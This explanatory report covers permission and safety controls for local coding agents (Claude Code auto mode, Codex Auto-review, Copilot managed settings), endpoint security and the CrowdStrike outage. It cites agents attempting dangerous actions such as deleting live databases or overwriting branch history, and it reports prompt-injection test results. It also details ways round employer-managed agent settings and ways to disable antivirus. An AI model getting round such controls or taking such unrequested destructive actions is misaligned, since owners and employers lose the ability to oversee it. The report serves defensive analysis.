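Those broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole scripting language, which permits nearly as much. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. About 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions presumably ran in containers, as Anthropic recommends, so not all of them were reckless.

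Users who keep permission prompts on approve 97% of them. An earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and a careful reader would approve it too. Anthropic points out that users reject 3% of actions but 39% of plans. But people can reject a plan because they want a different design, so the contrast doesn't show that they are missing dangerous commands.

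Evidence from outside Anthropic also connects loosened settings with the burden of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to user review in 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 of them, according to the paper, users had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, a few of which also belong to the first group, the prompt gave the user too little information, a problem unrelated to fatigue. For example, a command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits anything inside the script.

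*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reviews research on browser warnings, which has found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. How far this applies to coding agents is less certain. Phone permissions cover a fixed set of resources, such as the camera, while an agent can propose a new command at every step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions.

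Users also grant more freedom as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study of people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

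Anthropic describes the shift towards automatic approval as trust that built up steadily. It also acknowledges that manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have been adjusting the product to suit themselves. The rise also may not mean that the same people changed their habits, because only heavy users reach 750 sessions within a few months, and they may have been less cautious from the start.

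The interruptions suggest that experienced users watch the agent and step in instead of approving actions in advance. But an agent that works without stopping probably does more in each turn, giving users more to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate per turn doesn't prove that they are paying closer attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruption also helps only when someone is watching and the damage happens slowly enough to stop. A command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts.

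### Tests of users and the classifier

Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research firm. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew the firm was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

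Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone, and let 110 through.

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Many must have either not read the prompts or not recognised the danger.

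This is good evidence that routine prompts are a poor way to catch a rare dangerous command. It is weaker evidence about how machine owners behave at work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone whose company's database is at stake may read prompts more closely, though the testers may also have read more closely because they knew they were being evaluated. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably favours the classifier, since Anthropic built it to recognise such commands. The published results don't show how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, or whether testers would have done better with fewer prompts and clearer explanations.

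Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

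Unlike the experiment, these figures cover people with their own projects at stake. But users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the chance of serious harm in an ordinary session. If the safety systems also flagged dangerous attempts that auto mode had already blocked, the auto mode group would contain more harmless sessions, which would distort the comparison. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions.

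The classifier's worst result comes from Anthropic's earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions with employees. The two-stage classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, whereas the fast filter alone missed 6.6%. With so few cases, the two-stage classifier's true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic included some of the actions because an employee had refused them, so an attentive person had already caught those. Although the testers' results show that people often overlook danger, these cases show that people who pay attention can notice things the classifier misses.

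In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The company calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who use bypass mode and "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully.

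Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic never had access to, fell from 12% to 7%. This shows the classifier can improve against attacks it wasn't tuned on. It doesn't show whether the earlier 17% miss rate has fallen, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the earlier misses mostly came from misread consent.

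### Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox than Claude Code does, and needs approval from the user or the Auto-review agent only for tasks that go beyond it. Codex's bypass mode is called Full Access. A lenient verdict from Auto-review lets one request out of the sandbox. With Claude Code's classifier, a lenient verdict lets a command run with the user's ordinary privileges, unless the user has turned on Claude Code's separate sandbox. The drawback of Codex's approach is that it has to request approval for harmless tasks that need the network. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, since people have to configure each new capability.

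The only direct comparison comes from a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks could have led to stolen data or financial fraud, and the table gives the share that succeeded.

| Agent and model | With a reviewing model | In bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
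| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that succeeded in Full Access mode. Claude Code's classifier had very few attacks left to stop, because the models had already resisted nearly every one. The result is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's models resist these attacks than that auto mode works better than Auto-review.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it in support of its own product. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. The attackers had refined their attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks weren't tailored to OpenAI's model. The tested versions date from July 2026, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

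### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option, with a preview for Team plan customers on 24 March and a general release on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). At launch, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but Enterprise customers and people who used the models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google still had to turn it on.

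That exception lasted about six weeks. According to Anthropic's release notes, by 28 September interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan and provider, unless someone had configured another mode. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

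Some sessions still start in manual mode, including automated runs, sessions with older models that auto mode doesn't support, and sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law. Administrators can switch auto mode off for everyone. Claude Code also keeps the mode a user has saved, although it asks some of these users once whether they would like to change it.

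Defaults matter because many people never choose. Jeroen Vonk, a developer who had already chosen auto mode, observes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it". But defaults have limited power. When manual approval was the default, a quarter of sessions still began in bypass mode. People readily keep a default they don't notice, but one that interrupts them dozens of times a day gives them a reason to change it.

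### Whose judgement

A vendor's default has several advantages over asking the user to approve each action. The classifier doesn't tire during a session, and it can take into account a script the agent wrote earlier, whereas an approval prompt may show only the command that runs it. Anthropic learns from failures across many users and can send everyone a new rule in the next update. In 2026, for instance, it began to block agents from requesting the credentials of the cloud machine they run on. Some rules also protect people other than the machine's owner. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from deleting other users' jobs on a shared cluster or disabling tests that guard a product's security. These actions put other people at risk, and the owner has no special right to take those risks for them.

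The objection is that Anthropic now decides what counts as dangerous, and can change that decision. Its engineering write-up listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the blocked actions. The current documentation allows pushes to any branch of the repository Claude Code is working in, including main, with some exceptions for branches that publish software. Either rule is defensible, since many developers working alone push to the main branch all day, while a team may require a colleague's review first. An owner who wants to be asked before such a push can add a rule, but has to know that the default has changed.

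Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, makes a similar complaint about auto mode as a whole, arguing that the new default may have weakened teams' safety without anyone approving the change. This is right for teams that read their prompts, and Anthropic's own comparison with careful reviewers supports it, but the change probably improved safety for teams that clicked through them. Ganglani also calls the change quiet, although Anthropic announced it in August and Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default. Still, when he wrote on 23 November, eight weeks after the default had reached every plan, he expected that many teams had not noticed.

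A blind spot in the central classifier also affects everyone who relies on it, whereas careless users miss different commands on different days. An attacker who finds the blind spot can use it repeatedly. Owners can print and read the built-in rules, which makes the system more open than many security products. But they can't similarly inspect the model that interprets the rules, and a notice of a blocked action usually names the rule without explaining how the classifier applied it.

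Anthropic's commercial interest in the new default is also relevant. It sells the use of its models, and agents that run for hours use them more than agents that wait for approval. The announcement promotes longer autonomous work and reports that, among business customers who adopted the product, auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the safety results wrong, and Anthropic also published the 17% miss rate and stopped charging subscribers for the classifier. But nearly all the evidence for the new default comes from Anthropic or firms it hired, so an independent trial on real projects would be more informative than another internal comparison.

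The classifier often can't tell what the user agreed to, but it doesn't lose attention as users often do. makandra's *Auto Mode in Claude Code*, a software company's note for developers, says that an AI classifier can't be as safe as thorough manual checking, but that people are slow at checking and prone to clicking through. A sensible arrangement would leave routine commands to the classifier and save the user's attention for the few where a mistake would be serious. Auto mode permits this, since ask rules still bring up a prompt, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. By default, however, users have to decide which commands to review themselves.

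Whether the new default improved safety overall depends on whose settings it changed. It switched users from manual mode to auto mode if they had never chosen a mode. This probably made careless reviewers safer and careful ones somewhat less safe, unless they switched back. Nobody has published how many users belong to each group, although the testers' results suggest that careful reviewers are a minority. Users who had made bypass mode their default had the most to gain, because they had no check at all, but Claude Code kept their setting and showed them at most one prompt to reconsider. Anthropic could have switched them too, but that would have overridden their explicit choice about their own machines.

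## Company-managed agents: the employer's rules come first

A company that gives its staff a local agent usually owns the computers and data the agent could damage. If the agent deletes a live database, the company bears the loss first, so it has good reason to decide for its employees whether the agent uses permission prompts or bypass mode. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot therefore accept managed settings that override the employee's. How hard these settings are to circumvent depends on where the organisation stores them and who else has write access to that location.

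### How the rules reach the machine

Claude Code looks for managed settings in four places. Anthropic ranks them as follows, with the highest priority at the top.

| Source | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Settings that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's server, or from a gateway the company runs | The company's account owners |
| A policy in the operating system, usually installed by device-management software | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
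| A settings file in a system folder | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| The user's own part of the Windows registry, a database of settings | The employee |

Device-management software lets an IT department install programs and settings on many computers remotely. The server route doesn't need it, because Claude Code downloads the rules when it starts and checks for changes every hour. The employee's own settings, the project's settings and any options the employee types when starting the program rank below all four sources. They cannot override a managed value, although Claude Code accepts a stricter value from the employee for a few settings.

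By default, Claude Code follows the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain. If the IT department installs a file of bans and a colleague later uses the web console to choose a default model for everyone, the bans stop applying because the console outranks the file. Claude Code shows no warning, though its status command lists the source it skipped. Administrators can set it to combine the sources instead.

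Employees can refuse some changes the company makes through the server, but only by not using the agent. If the new settings would run commands on the machine or redirect its network traffic, Claude Code asks the employee to approve them in an interactive session, and exits if the employee refuses.

### A worked example

An employee who is tired of permission prompts writes a personal rule that allows every shell command. The project's shared file allows only the command that runs the tests. The company's managed file forbids reading secrets such as login keys and turns off bypass mode. The session is in manual mode, and the sandbox is off, as it is by default.

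The managed file replaces single values, such as the bypass setting. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code merges lists of permission rules, so developers can add entries to the company's list but can't remove any. Claude Code then checks the merged rules in its usual order, with bans first. The last column of the table shows the result if the company also switched on a lock that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the company's.

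| Attempt | Deciding rule | Result | With the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a login key with its file-reading tool | The company's ban | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent runs the tests | The employee's and the project's permission | Runs without a prompt | Prompt |
| The agent deletes an old build folder | The employee's permission | Runs without a prompt | Prompt |
| The agent runs a script that reads the login key | The employee's permission | Runs without a prompt | Prompt |
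| The employee starts a session in bypass mode | The company's setting | Refused | Refused |

The employer wins both direct conflicts, over the key and over bypass mode. But the employee's broad rule stays in force because nothing in the managed file contradicts it, and for shell commands it has nearly the same effect as bypass mode. The script also exposes a weakness similar to the one in Hermes, because the company's ban covers the agent's file-reading tool but not shell commands. Anthropic warns of the same problem with network access, since a ban on the agent's web tool doesn't stop a shell command from downloading a page.

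The sandbox can stop the script from opening banned files. Claude Code applies its read bans to sandboxed commands too, according to *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a guide to these settings from the security company PromptArmor. The employer has to enable the sandbox and also set Claude Code to stop if the sandbox can't start. Without that second setting, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed.

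The lock deals with the broad permission, but it also discards any stricter rules the employee has written. An employee who had banned all pushes to a shared repository would lose that ban, so Anthropic advises companies to copy the bans they rely on into the managed file. Without the lock, the managed rules are a minimum, and employees can add stricter ones.

The employee's broad rule would have little effect in auto mode, because Claude Code suspends such rules there. Turning off bypass mode leaves auto mode available, so a company that wants its staff to approve actions themselves has to turn off auto mode separately.

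### When the settings don't arrive

If Claude Code has already fetched the employer's rules from the server, it starts with a saved copy and checks for a newer one in the background. An employee can edit the saved copy, but the next successful fetch overwrites the changes.

The first start is less secure. If the employee signs in as the program starts, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the rules. If they haven't arrived by then, or if the employee had signed in earlier, it opens the session while the download continues, so the session briefly runs without those rules. If the download fails and there is no saved copy, Anthropic says Claude Code warns the user and continues without the server's rules, though any rules on the machine still apply.

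A company can instead use a setting that makes Claude Code exit unless it has just downloaded the current rules. This protects against an employee who deletes the saved copy and blocks the download, but a fault in the settings service could then stop every developer from working. That risk is smaller than it sounds, because this kind of delivery requires a direct connection to Anthropic's server, and the model normally runs behind the same address, so Claude Code is of little use anyway when that address is unreachable. For a company with customer data on its laptops, refusing to start seems the better choice.

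The instruction to refuse normally arrives with the other server settings, so it can't protect a machine that has never downloaded them. To cover the first start, the company has to put the instruction in a device policy or a local file. Anthropic can also impose the requirement on customers with Team and Enterprise accounts.

Claude Code won't start if a syntax error makes the local managed file unreadable. But if an administrator tries to protect the policy by restricting access to the file so tightly that the employee's account can't read it, and there is no other managed source, every session starts without the company's rules.

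### GitHub Copilot and Codex

On 17 June 2026, GitHub gave companies a way to turn off bypass mode in Copilot's command-line program and in the code editor VS Code. *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes the setting, which has the same name as Anthropic's, `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, and goes in a file that each company keeps in a private repository. Copilot downloads the file for everyone on the company's plan. By late July, companies could also deliver the setting through device-management software or a local file, and it covered the Copilot app and cloud agent too.

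Copilot ranks its settings sources differently from Claude Code. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* puts device management first, then the server, then a local file and finally the user's settings. The ranking hardly matters for bypass mode, because the strictest value from any source applies. A central administrator therefore can't accidentally re-enable bypass mode on a machine where the IT department has turned it off.

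Copilot is also stricter about permissions. By November, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, companies could set deny, ask and allow rules. When several sources have allow lists, Copilot permits an action without a prompt only if it appears on all of them. Claude Code instead adds the employee's entries to the company's unless the company locks the list. A company's ask rule in Copilot also requires approval every time, even if the employee has just approved the same action.

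In July, GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* said that turning off bypass mode would ensure that a person reviewed each command, file access and web request. The November documentation says that read-only operations and requests covered by the rules can still run without a prompt. Commands that Copilot considers safe can also run without one in an "assisted" mode, which has a separate setting to turn it off. A company that followed the July instructions and did nothing more may have less human review than it expects.

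Codex separates requirements, which employees can't relax, from defaults, which they can change during a session. In OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a company blocks bypass mode by listing the approval and sandbox modes it permits and leaving out those without prompts or a sandbox, because there is no single switch for it. If an employee asks for a forbidden mode, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies them. Company rules about individual commands can only require a prompt or forbid the command, and the strictest matching rule applies. In its own deployment, OpenAI makes the sandbox a requirement and turns on Auto-review through an ordinary setting.

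| | Claude Code | Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranking source | Vendor's server or company gateway | Device management | OpenAI's server |
| Lower-ranking company sources | Mostly ignored by default | Can still add bans and turn off bypass mode | Fill in whatever the higher source leaves open |
| Employee's own permissions | Add to the company's unless locked | Can't widen the company's list | Can't override a company ban or required prompt |
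| No current rules at start-up | Uses a saved copy or starts without them; the company can require a fresh download | The company can require a fresh download | Uses a recent saved copy; behaviour without one may depend on the version |

The last entry for Codex is vague because OpenAI's guide and its code have differed. In June the guide said that Codex would start without the server's rules if it had no valid copy and couldn't download one. Published Codex code instead blocks the configuration from loading for Business and Enterprise accounts in that situation. A company that depends on either behaviour should test it on the version its staff use.

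Codex's group policies can also surprise administrators, as Claude Code's ignored file can. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that Codex processes policies from top to bottom, and that an administrator can set it to stop at a match. Codex then skips every policy below the match, including the workspace-wide restrictions. OpenAI offers a preview of the policy for a particular user, which would show administrators the mistake before they save it.

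### What the employer can see

Managed settings can also let a company collect information about the employees who use the agent. A company can have Copilot send usage data to a server of its choice. By default, the data omits the employee's account name and the content of the work, but the company can add either. If the company turns everything on, it receives the employee's prompts, the agent's answers, and the commands and their output. GitHub warns that this data may include source code and secrets, and recommends collecting only what an audit or investigation needs.

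A company that uses Claude Code can run a gateway between its developers and the model, and log each request and who made it. These logs help a security team reconstruct an accident. A manager can also use them to see how an employee spends the day, and to read questions the employee might not have wanted to ask a colleague. The company can block Claude Code's operational reports to Anthropic, though the conversation still goes to whoever runs the model.

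### Where the employer's control stops

Many developers have administrator rights because they often install software, so they can edit the managed file or the operating system's policy. Device-management software can restore the original on a schedule, which limits how long a change lasts, but the agent itself has no equivalent of the tamper protection in endpoint security products. Codex signs its saved copy of the server's rules to discourage casual editing, but it is open source, so a determined employee could build a version that doesn't check the signature.

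Employees can use some gaps without administrator rights over Windows. Many developers on Windows laptops work in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. By default, Claude Code in WSL doesn't read the Windows policy and looks instead for a managed file in a Linux folder that the employee can write to. A company can extend the Windows policy to WSL with one setting, but only if it knows the setting exists. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines don't read the policy on the employee's laptop either, so their rules have to come from the server. GitHub (2026) warns companies that their least-covered surface limits how strong their governance can be.

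An employer's rules are even harder to enforce on personal devices used for work. The company's server settings are tied to the employee's work account, so they can reach a home computer that a local file or device policy would not. But Anthropic calls them a client-side control, not a security boundary, and says that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. For example, if an employee sets Claude Code to use a different provider's server, it no longer downloads the company's rules. The option to make Claude Code refuse to start doesn't help, because it applies only to sessions that would have downloaded the rules.

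An employee can also avoid the employer's rules by signing in with a personal account, since the rules come from the organisation that owns the account. A company can require Claude Code on its own laptops to accept only company accounts. To do the same on a home computer, it would first have to enrol the machine in device management, which gives the employer power over a device it doesn't own. Keeping sensitive code and data off unmanaged devices is less intrusive, but it makes working on them much less convenient.

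None of these settings govern an agent that the company hasn't approved. Claude Code's managed settings apply only to Claude Code, and an employee who finds them too strict can install OpenClaw or send requests to a model from another program. The company's usage reports won't include that work, so they can show a high rate of compliance while the riskiest activity happens elsewhere. Staff surveys are also unreliable, because they depend on people admitting to something their employer forbids. A question about "AI tools" may also put someone who pasted a paragraph into a chatbot in the same category as someone who gave an agent the company's passwords.

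Unapproved agents can also arrive without any employee breaking a rule. A rule for staff would not have stopped the Cline update that installed OpenClaw. To find or block such a program, a company has to control what software can run on its machines, or which devices and programs can use its accounts.

Freelancers, students and hobbyists have no employer to set minimum safety rules. They can put a managed settings file on their own computer and work from an account without administrator rights, which would at least make them pause before loosening the rules. But they know the administrator's password, and nobody will restore the file if they delete it. Without this setup, their protection depends on the developer's defaults.

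## Endpoint security: protection the user cannot switch off

Endpoint security is software that protects individual computers from attack, and an organisation's security team usually runs it. It has to keep working even if malicious software has gained administrator rights or the employee wants to remove it. Vendors therefore give it deep access to the operating system, manage it from a central console and lock its settings. In July 2024 this design let one faulty update crash millions of computers. In 2026 vendors began using these products to monitor local agents too.

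### How it resists removal

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security vendors run part of their products in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A driver, a component that runs in the kernel, can observe new processes and files across the whole machine and block them. It can also load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. And it is hard to remove, and vendors want their products to survive malware and malicious insiders "even when those attackers have admin-level privileges". However, running code in the kernel reduces resilience. Most programs run in user mode, where Windows can shut down one that misbehaves without harming the rest, but kernel code can't fail and restart that way.

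Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, has a lock called tamper protection that keeps scanning and behaviour monitoring on and updates arriving. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* warns administrators that a change to a locked setting may appear to succeed even though Defender has blocked it. In an organisation, Defender also alerts the security team to the attempt, which is often a sign of a larger attack.

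Who can turn the lock off depends on who manages the machine.

| Machine | Who can turn off tamper protection | What happens to other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Home PC | Anyone with administrator rights, in the Windows Security app | Defender stops other users and programs from changing the locked settings |
| Company-managed PC | The security team, from a central console | Defender ignores changes made on the machine |
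| Company-managed Mac | Whoever controls the device-management policy, if there is one | The policy overrides the console and any local setting |

On a home PC, tamper protection is on by default, and Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* explains how the owner can switch it off in a few clicks. The protection is meant to stop programs that run with the owner's rights from changing security settings. IMDA wanted a similar separation for OpenClaw, with safeguards that the owner can change but the agent can't. Windows provides this separation for antivirus on a single laptop.

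On a managed PC, Defender's lock also applies to an employee with administrator rights, whereas that employee could edit Claude Code's managed settings file. If someone needs to change a locked setting, the security team can put the machine into a troubleshooting mode. When that mode ends, Defender restores the locked settings.

Even with these protections, an administrator ultimately controls the machine. Microsoft describes a common attack in which someone installs a driver with a known flaw and uses it to get into the kernel, where they can disable Defender. Windows can refuse to load such drivers, but only if they are already on its blocklist. An owner can also erase the disk and reinstall Windows. A company has a good chance of noticing when one of its machines stops reporting, but a home user has nobody watching. Tamper protection is therefore much stronger when someone monitors the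 alerts.

### The outage of 19 July 2024

The American security company CrowdStrike sells a product called Falcon, which runs a program called the sensor on each computer. The sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel. At the time, customers could install each new version of the sensor at once or stay one or two versions behind. Between releases, CrowdStrike also sent small files of detection rules from its cloud so that the sensor could recognise new attack techniques.

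CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a counting error. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For months this did no harm because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The rules CrowdStrike used in testing also accepted any value for that input.

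On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. The program that checks rules before release was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21, so it approved them. Each sensor that received the rules then tried to read the missing value and read past the end of its list. This code ran in the kernel, so the error crashed Windows too, whereas an ordinary program might have crashed alone.

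CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Staff had to individually repair computers that kept crashing before they could download the corrected version, in some cases after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

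Customers could not refuse the file. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), they could choose which sensor version to run, but that choice did not apply to the rule files. A company that stayed two versions behind got the faulty rules as quickly as everyone else, and was unaffected only if its sensors were older than version 7.11. The rule files are configuration data, not code, as CrowdStrike stresses, but data can crash the kernel if kernel code mishandles it. CrowdStrike had also released these files without the staged rollout it used for new sensor versions.

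CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check how many inputs it has before reading them, and it now tests rules with specific values in every field. It also releases rules in stages, beginning with its own machines. Customers can now take new rules early, wait for the default phased rollout, or pause updates, according to *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit. CIS chose the default for the members whose machines it monitors, and warned that a paused sensor gradually becomes less effective.

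Of these changes, the staged rollout would probably have prevented most of the damage. The right to pause is less useful, because a customer can't tell in advance which update is faulty, and pausing all of them leaves machines open to new attacks. Staging also makes most customers wait longer for rules that may be urgent, but if a fault appears within minutes, even a short delay between groups would spare most machines.

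### Out of the kernel, slowly

Microsoft has tried to reduce the damage that a faulty security product can do to a machine. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of tools that let antivirus products run in user mode, as ordinary apps do. The result, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), Windows notifies the security product of activity involving files, processes and settings, and the product can have Windows block it. Windows also has recovery mechanisms in case the product or one of its rules causes trouble at start-up. SecurityWeek reports that vendors in Microsoft's antivirus partner programme must also release updates gradually and monitor their effects.

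The move has only begun. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release their first products that support the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike expects to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft plans a preview for Defender. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests it intends to keep a kernel driver. A repeat of the 2024 crash therefore remains technically possible, although staged releases should limit how many machines it affects.

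Microsoft had suggested after the outage that European competition policy was partly to blame. A spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that a 2009 undertaking to the European Commission was one reason Windows protected its kernel less than Apple's Mac system did. Vumetric's *EU gave CrowdStrike the keys to the Windows kernel, claims Microsoft* (2024) summarises a report that is sceptical of this claim. Rich Gibbons, a software licensing expert quoted by Computer Weekly, reads the undertaking as requiring Microsoft to give other security companies the same kernel access it has. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities* mentions an exception to the duty to document the interfaces involved, where doing so would create security risks.

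On that reading, the undertaking required equal access, and Microsoft could have provided it outside the kernel if it had moved its own products out too. The new platform is a step toward this. Microsoft's claim has some merit for the years before such a platform existed, because while Defender relied on the kernel, shutting rivals out of it would have given Microsoft an advantage. But the claim doesn't show that Europe forced Microsoft to keep outside code in the Windows kernel indefinitely.

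The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability & Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a trade-off between security and ease of market entry. The trade-off remains under the new platform, but in a different form. Vendors that leave the kernel depend on Microsoft, which sells a competing product, to decide what their products can observe and block.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and claims more than $500 million in losses, according to ASIS International. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that its liability should be under $10 million (Fortune, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). CrowdStrike's standard contract terms limit its liability, so even a customer who proves the company was at fault can recover only a small part of the loss.

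Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, partly over consent. Delta says it had not enabled automatic updates and that CrowdStrike forced the file onto its systems, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. CrowdStrike says the subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. The court may have to decide whether a customer who buys centrally managed protection has agreed in advance to any rules the vendor later sends.

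In May 2025 the judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and of computer trespass through an alleged unauthorised back door. She dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation, and CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* notes that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. The gross negligence claim could be worth the most, because many courts won't enforce a contract's limit on liability if the company was grossly negligent. But the judge decided only whether Delta's allegations, if true, would support its claims. CrowdStrike maintains that Delta turned down help and that Delta's own flawed systems prolonged the disruption. There appears to have been no decision on damages as of early December 2026.

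Other people who lost money have had mixed results in court. In January 2026 a judge dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's investors (Bloomberg Government, *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage*, 2026). Later that month another judge allowed Delta's passengers to pursue some of their claims against the airline (Caulder, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, 2026). Delta may have to compensate passengers for disruption caused by an update it says it never accepted, and then recover what it can from CrowdStrike.

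### Malware and agents

Malware and a hijacked agent pose much the same problem because both act with the user's own privileges. Windows permissions alone don't show whether the user wanted a file deleted or uploaded, so antivirus software and an agent's safety layer both have to rely on other signs.

Hardly anyone wants ransomware to encrypt their files, so when antivirus software blocks it, that is what the owner wants too. For exceptions, such as a security researcher who keeps malware samples, antivirus programs offer exclusions, a list of files and folders to leave alone. An agent's safety layer goes against its owner's wishes much more often, because the owner may have asked for the action it blocks. Deleting a branch or overwriting a database can be a disaster in one project and routine in another.

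How firmly a vendor or employer should lock a protection depends on whether owners have good reason to change it. A check for prompt injection is close to antivirus. Owners rarely want an agent to obey a stranger's hidden instructions, so most lose little if they can't turn the check off. Locking rules about risky commands needs a better justification, such as an employer's responsibility for the data, because it takes away decisions that owners have good reasons to make differently.

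### Endpoint products that watch agents

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* warned companies that OpenClaw had limited built-in security controls. Microsoft has since added functions to the business version of Defender that find local agents on a company's machines and check what some of them do.

The first covers more than 20 agents on Windows and Macs, and Microsoft lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw among them. It can therefore reveal some unapproved agents, which managed settings don't apply to. An agent that Defender doesn't recognise can go undetected.

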